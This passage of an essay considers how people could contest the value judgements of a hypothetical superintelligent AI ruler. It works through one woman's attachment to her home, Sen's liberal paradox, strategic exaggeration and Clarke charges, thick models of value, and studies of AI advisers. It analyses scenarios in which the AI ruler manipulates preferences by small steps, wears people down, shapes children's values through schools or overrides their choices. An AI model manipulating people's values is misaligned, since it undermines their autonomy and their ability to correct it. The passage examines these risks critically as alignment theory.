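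The ruler could ask Mara for permission before trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues propose a demanding form of this, in which an AI may act only if the person would prefer the result to being left alone, whatever state of mind they could end up in. Under this rule, the ruler could rescue Mara from a collapsing wall, because she would want that whether she loved the house or not. It couldn't move her merely to make her like flats, because the Mara who values the house at 6 would object.

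That is the result she would hope for, but the rule would also forbid the piano lessons, because the boy who hates the first one would object. It might also stop anyone from encouraging Jayamma to expect equal pay, if she preferred not to be disturbed. A weaker rule would require only the person's present self to agree, but the ruler could then proceed by small steps. Mara at 6 might agree to a change that would bring her down to 5, then at 5 to one that would bring her to 4, and so on until she reached 2, though at 6 she would have refused to end up there.

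Finally, the ruler could maintain the house for two years and let Mara return whenever she liked. This would help to show whether her contentment was adaptive in Elster's sense. He suggested that a preference should reverse when lost options return if it came only from lacking them, but not if it came from experience of both. If Mara could return to the house and still chose the flat, she would probably have learned something about herself.

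She might also stay out of habit. A right to return is worth little to someone who no longer wants to, and by then her brother may have moved away. Some choices change people so deeply that being free to go back can't undo the change. Even so, this test depends less on everyone's honesty than the others do, because it relies on what Mara does when she has a real alternative rather than on anyone's account of why she changed.

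Citizens could also remove much of the ruler's motive to change what people want. They could require it to record Mara's answer when it first proposes the move, before trying to influence her, and to use that answer in its decision unless she asks to change it. The ruler could still argue with her and invite her to lunch, but wearing her down would not be enough to get her out of the house.

This protects only people who already have a preference to record. Mara's nephew is four and has no opinion about where sensible people live. If the ruler's schools teach him that sensible people live on high ground, he will probably never object to a move, and there will be no earlier answer to compare with the one he gives.

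## How much of a decision a values challenge can reach

Suppose citizens have every protection they want. The ruler takes each person's word about what she values and doesn't try to change her answer. Mara says 6, so every calculation that concerns her uses 6. Most of the ruler's decisions might still be the same, because they seldom depend on what one person values.

### When the ruler agrees with her and decides against her

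Mara's house was a favourable case for a values challenge because the ruler's policy compared her attachment with only one other number. Most government decisions affect many people. To decide whether to build a road past her garden, for example, the ruler adds up everyone else's gains and losses, then subtracts Mara's loss. Correcting that loss from 3 to 6 changes the decision only if the others' gains exceed their losses by between 3 and 6. If the balance for everyone else is equally likely to fall anywhere from 500 against the road to 500 in favour, the correction matters in 3 cases out of 1,000. If the road affects only a few neighbours and their balance lies between 10 against and 10 in favour, it matters in 3 cases out of 20.

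A mistake the ruler makes about everyone is more serious. If it undervalues attachment to home by 3 units in each of 200 households along the route, it underestimates the total loss by 600 units. Correcting the mistake would reverse the decision even if the gains had seemed to exceed the losses by 500. People who object to a shared decision would therefore do better to bring their values challenges together.

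Other decisions affect mainly one person, such as whether she has an operation, who she lives with and how she spends her evenings. If people have the kind of sovereignty over their own lives that Feinberg described, Mara's word can settle these decisions, whereas she supplies only one of many figures for the decision about the road.

Her challenge may still help her even if the ruler builds the road. If the ruler accepts her figure of 6 for the loss, it owes her compensation for that amount, and it might move the road fifty metres or put up a wall.

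### A small protected sphere

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that giving each person the final say on even a few matters can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative. His examples of such matters are the colour of a person's walls and whether she sleeps on her back or her belly, which she would decide however much the neighbours mind.

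The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes his best-known case. Two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

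Suppose each man has the final say on whether he himself reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". Lewd therefore gets the book, but both men would prefer Prude to read it. If society follows preferences that everyone shares, "Prude reads" must also rank above "Lewd reads", which makes the ranking circular.

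Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, avoid cycles (such as A above B, B above C and C above A), follow every preference that everyone shares, and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

Some economists call Lewd's and Prude's preferences "meddlesome" and would guarantee these rights only among people who mind their own business. But the same pattern can come from affection. Suppose the ruler offers Mara and her brother a dry flat with room for one. He worries about her and most wants her to take it, but he would rather take it himself than have them both stay by the river. Mara wants them both to stay, but if one has to go, she would rather go herself, because he would be lonely in town. If each decides only about their own move, she stays and he goes, though both would have preferred that she go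 and he stay. A rule that ignored meddlesome preferences would have to ignore their concern for each other.

In practice they would probably talk it over, and Mara could agree to go if he stayed. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker kind of right in 1974 that leaves room for such bargains. A superintelligent ruler could predict the bargain and order Mara into the flat, on the grounds that everyone concerned prefers it. If her right is to mean anything, the ruler must suggest the bargain and let them make it. Two people can usually reach an agreement, but ten thousand may not, which would leave them with a result they all like less.

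The ruler might offer a narrower right that covers only choices nobody else minds. Two of Sen's critics, Hillinger and Lapham, understood liberalism in roughly this way. Sen (1971) replied, in a paper also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that their principle would defend a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects", and called it an "empty box". Mara's brother minds much of what she does, so the narrower right would give her very little.

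Other critics think Sen misdescribed rights. They argue that Prude's right to leave a book unread is a right to act, which doesn't determine how society should rank the results. That may be a better account of rights, but it doesn't make either man happier with the outcome. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's account of freedom also faces a version of Sen's conflict, and that restricting people's preferences doesn't easily resolve it. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can persist even if the theory allows for people who understand the same events differently.

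### When exaggeration pays

Shared decisions are also difficult if the ruler has to take people's word for what they value, because one person can change the outcome by exaggerating. Suppose a dam would keep fields dry for two of Mara's neighbours, a benefit worth 6 to one and 2 to the other. Its lake would cover the meadow behind her house, which is worth 7 to her. The gains come to 8 and the loss to 7, so the ruler builds the dam. If Mara says the meadow is worth 9 to her, the ruler doesn't build it, and her neighbours lose a benefit worth 8 so that she can keep a meadow worth 7.

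If the ruler published its thresholds in advance, lying would be even easier, because Mara would know that reporting any figure above 8 would save the meadow.

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke described a charge that removes the temptation. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the amount that everyone else loses from the change. If Mara's report stops the dam, her neighbours lose a total of 8, so she pays 8.

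| Mara's true loss | Loss she reports | Dam | Her payment | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | built | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | not built | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | not built | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 7 | built | 0 | 9 |

If the meadow is worth 7 to her, lying leaves her 1 worse off than telling the truth, and if it is worth 9, she does better to say so and pay. She gains by stopping the dam only if it would harm her more than it would help her neighbours. That is exactly when the ruler shouldn't build it, so the ruler doesn't have to know whether she is telling the truth.

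However, the neighbours have to pay the charge even when everyone is honest, because the ruler wouldn't build the dam without both of their reports. The one who gains 6 pays 5, since the other two people have a combined net loss of 5, and the one who gains 2 pays 1. If the ruler gave these 6 units to Mara for her meadow, she would have a reason to exaggerate, because the neighbours' payments rise with the loss she reports. She could claim 7.9 and collect 7.8. To keep her honest, the ruler has to spend the money elsewhere, and she gets no compensation for the meadow.

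People can also avoid the charge by working together. If Mara and her brother each claim a loss of 20, either claim would stop the dam without the other, so neither changes the decision alone and neither pays. Because the payments are in money, a rich neighbour can also protect his view more easily than Mara can protect her meadow.

The ruler could instead ask people to rank the options without saying how strongly they feel. With two options and a majority vote, nobody gains by lying, but two neighbours who would each gain 1 from a dam would outvote Mara, who would lose 7. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more outcomes are possible, every rule that always picks one winner from any set of rankings sometimes lets somebody gain by lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

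The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which 15 people rank four options, awarding 4 points to their favourite and 1 to their least favourite. One woman's third choice is about to beat her second choice by 52 points to 51. She moves her second choice to the top and her third to the bottom, so her second choice wins 52 to 51. Voters seldom know enough about other people's rankings to do this, and under some voting rules the calculation is very hard. These obstacles would be smaller for citizens with capable AI systems to advise them.

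A ruler that can check whether people are sincere may not need to ask them anything. If it can tell that Mara's 9 is a lie, it may also be able to tell that the truth is 7. If it can't detect the lie, it has to accept exaggeration or charge for it.

The dilemma doesn't cover every case. The ruler might detect Mara's lie and still need her to tell it the truth, just as a husband can often tell that his wife is hiding something without knowing what. It might also have to ask because she has a right to be asked, or because she is still making up her mind. But the better the ruler becomes at catching lies, the less it is likely to need her answers as information.

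None of this arises over an operation. If Mara's refusal settles the matter, she gains nothing by overstating how much she dislikes surgery.

### What counts as dignity

People usually express their values in words like home, dignity or honesty rather than in numbers, and two people who sincerely care about the same thing can disagree about what it requires. Suppose the ruler wants to put motion sensors in the bathrooms of old people who live alone. Mara thinks dignity means that nobody monitors her while she washes. Her neighbour, who fell last winter and lay on the tiles until morning, thinks lying there robbed him of his dignity.

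Philosophers call words like "dignity" thick because they describe something and judge it at the same time. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of telling an AI what people value lose this detail. A ranking of someone's preferences may show that she puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Plain-text instructions can be too vague. An AI told to "be helpful" might think that helping a student with a take-home exam means giving her the answers, refusing to give them or explaining the ideas.

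Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is about and how it connects with a person's other values. People could inspect and contest these records. For example, if a user said she wanted "healthy living", an assistant would find out whether she meant joy in physical activity or better test results. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

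One method of this kind has been tried. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) take from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only means to an end. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, her wish for somewhere they can talk intimately is one of her values, but her need for it to be open is only a means to an end.

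Their method uses GPT-4 to interview people and write each value on a card, as a short list of what the person pays attention to. Described this way, "honesty" is several values. One person may pay attention to how strong her evidence is, another to how her listener could misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to her.

Mara could correct a card like this line by line. If the ruler's card for what "home" means to her lists dry walls, familiar furniture and a short walk to the shops, she can cross them all out and write "my brother comes in without knocking". The ruler would learn much more from that than from "you have misread what home means to me", and Mara doesn't need to give a number.

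Cards help less when people have to agree on one policy. Klingefjord and colleagues tried their method with 500 Americans, who considered how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. GPT-4 wrote stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of 85 values. 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest.

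In about 4% of cases the researchers couldn't reconcile two values, so the map gave no recommendation and left the choice to the AI. These few cases may include the disputes people care about most, and a superintelligent ruler would decide them itself. The researchers also acknowledge that the AI could bias the method. A ruler that wrote the stories could influence which values people thought wiser.

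Mara can decide what dignity requires in her own bathroom, and her neighbour can still have his sensor. But a rule for every hospital ward has to be based on one meaning of "dignity", or on a compromise between several. Mara's authority over what she values doesn't entitle her to choose that meaning for everyone else.

### Options that nobody could have imagined

The concept of dignity has some bearing on bathroom sensors, but Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would have options that human concepts hardly fit, so people may be unable to instruct it sensibly. Nobody can give an example, because anyone who could describe such an option would already have thought of it. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, and tries out different instructions in fictional memoirs by the humans.

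In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. The ants start dying of a disease, and the humans can't help because they have never studied diseases. In another, the humans may study whatever they like but may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

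In another version, the anthill is sacred and the humans may do anything else to protect it. They spread across the galaxy to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to live on some of those planets, even in slightly different anthills.

In the final memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides they would probably like to travel near the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster.

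An ant could not usefully tell the Council that it had misread the ant's values, because nothing an ant cares about determines whether it should travel at that speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand it. Rosati similarly questioned whether a fully informed version of a person can speak for the actual person. The Council could instead give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for them.

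Conitzer grants that the comparison with ants is imperfect and says the problem isn't hopeless. Perhaps AI will never be that far ahead of people, or people will be able to understand everything important with enough help. He is sceptical of this, and points out that people have made little progress in a century towards grasping quantum physics intuitively.

The comparison probably makes people look more helpless than they would be. Mara can say what she cares about and ask how a plan would affect it, which no ant can do. If the ruler proposes a flood defence that no human could understand, she can still ask whether her brother will be living next door once it is finished, and later see whether the answer was true. Her values can therefore influence a decision she can't understand, but only over the effects she thinks to ask about.

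Mara could also refuse whatever she doesn't understand. The sacred anthill example shows what she might lose by doing so, and when a decision is shared she can't refuse on everyone's behalf. Still, much of what a ruler decided about one valley would concern houses, roads and clinics, and she understands those well enough to object.

### Sharing a person's reasons or her conclusion

A ruler can make the decision Mara wants but for reasons she dislikes, or start from what she cares about and make a decision she rejects. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two bothers people more.

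They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the person has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, they would have said roughly this:

- The adviser that shared her decision and her reasons told her to go to the party, because being there shows her friend that she cares.
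- The adviser that shared only her decision told her to go, because it would strengthen her reputation.
- The adviser that shared only her reasons told her to stay at home, because she can't sustain a friendship if she overextends herself.

When asked which adviser they would want to go to with a similar problem, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. So they didn't simply want an AI that agreed with them. Shared reasons don't fully explain their choices either, because sharing the participant's reasons made no clear difference when two advisers recommended the same decision.

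People may like to hear an unexpected conclusion argued from something they care about. A less interesting explanation is that the researchers may have misjudged what some participants wanted, because they inferred what participants would do in each dilemma from the questionnaire instead of asking them. Someone who values friendship highly may still want to stay at home and work, in which case the adviser that supposedly disagreed with her recommended what she already wanted.

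Participants next considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants. The adviser that shared only the participants' reasons lost its lead, and no adviser was clearly preferred. Participants rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. People whose values were more sharply ranked were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

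This suggests that some objections would be to a ruler's deciding for people, not to its misreading their values. Mara wants to stay, but she might listen to a ruler that said her brother would worry less if she moved. She might still object if it sent the van. Even a ruler that understood her perfectly would not have answered that objection, because she would be objecting to its making the decision for her.

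The evidence for this is limited, since the tasks were imaginary and participants didn't see how the advisers would handle them. Some may have refused because they doubted an adviser's competence or worried about who would take the blame. Participants were also free to refuse, which the ruler's citizens would not be.

### Which challenges could change which decisions

A challenge to the ruler's facts or reasoning could in principle change almost any decision, but Mara would seldom win one. She has a better chance of winning a values challenge, but it could change fewer decisions.

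| Decision | Challenge to facts or reasoning | Values challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Mara has an operation | Could change the ruler's advice | Settles the matter if she understands the choice |
| Whether she leaves her house | Could change it if she has seen something the ruler hasn't | Could change it unless the danger to rescue crews outweighs her attachment |
| Whether to build a dam that affects three households | Could change it if someone has local knowledge that the ruler lacks | Could change it if the totals are close, but people have a reason to exaggerate |
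| Whether to reform a country's pensions | Could expose a gap in the written reasoning, but people can't easily check the forecasts | Could change it if the ruler has misread many people in the same way |
| How much danger rescue crews should face | Could correct the estimate of the danger | Could correct what each person cares about, but not settle what is fair |
| What dignity requires in every hospital | Could correct facts, such as how often patients fall | Could settle what a patient wants for herself, but not the rule for everyone |
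| Whether to use a technology that nobody understands | Could hardly ever change it | Could change it only because of effects that people know to ask about |
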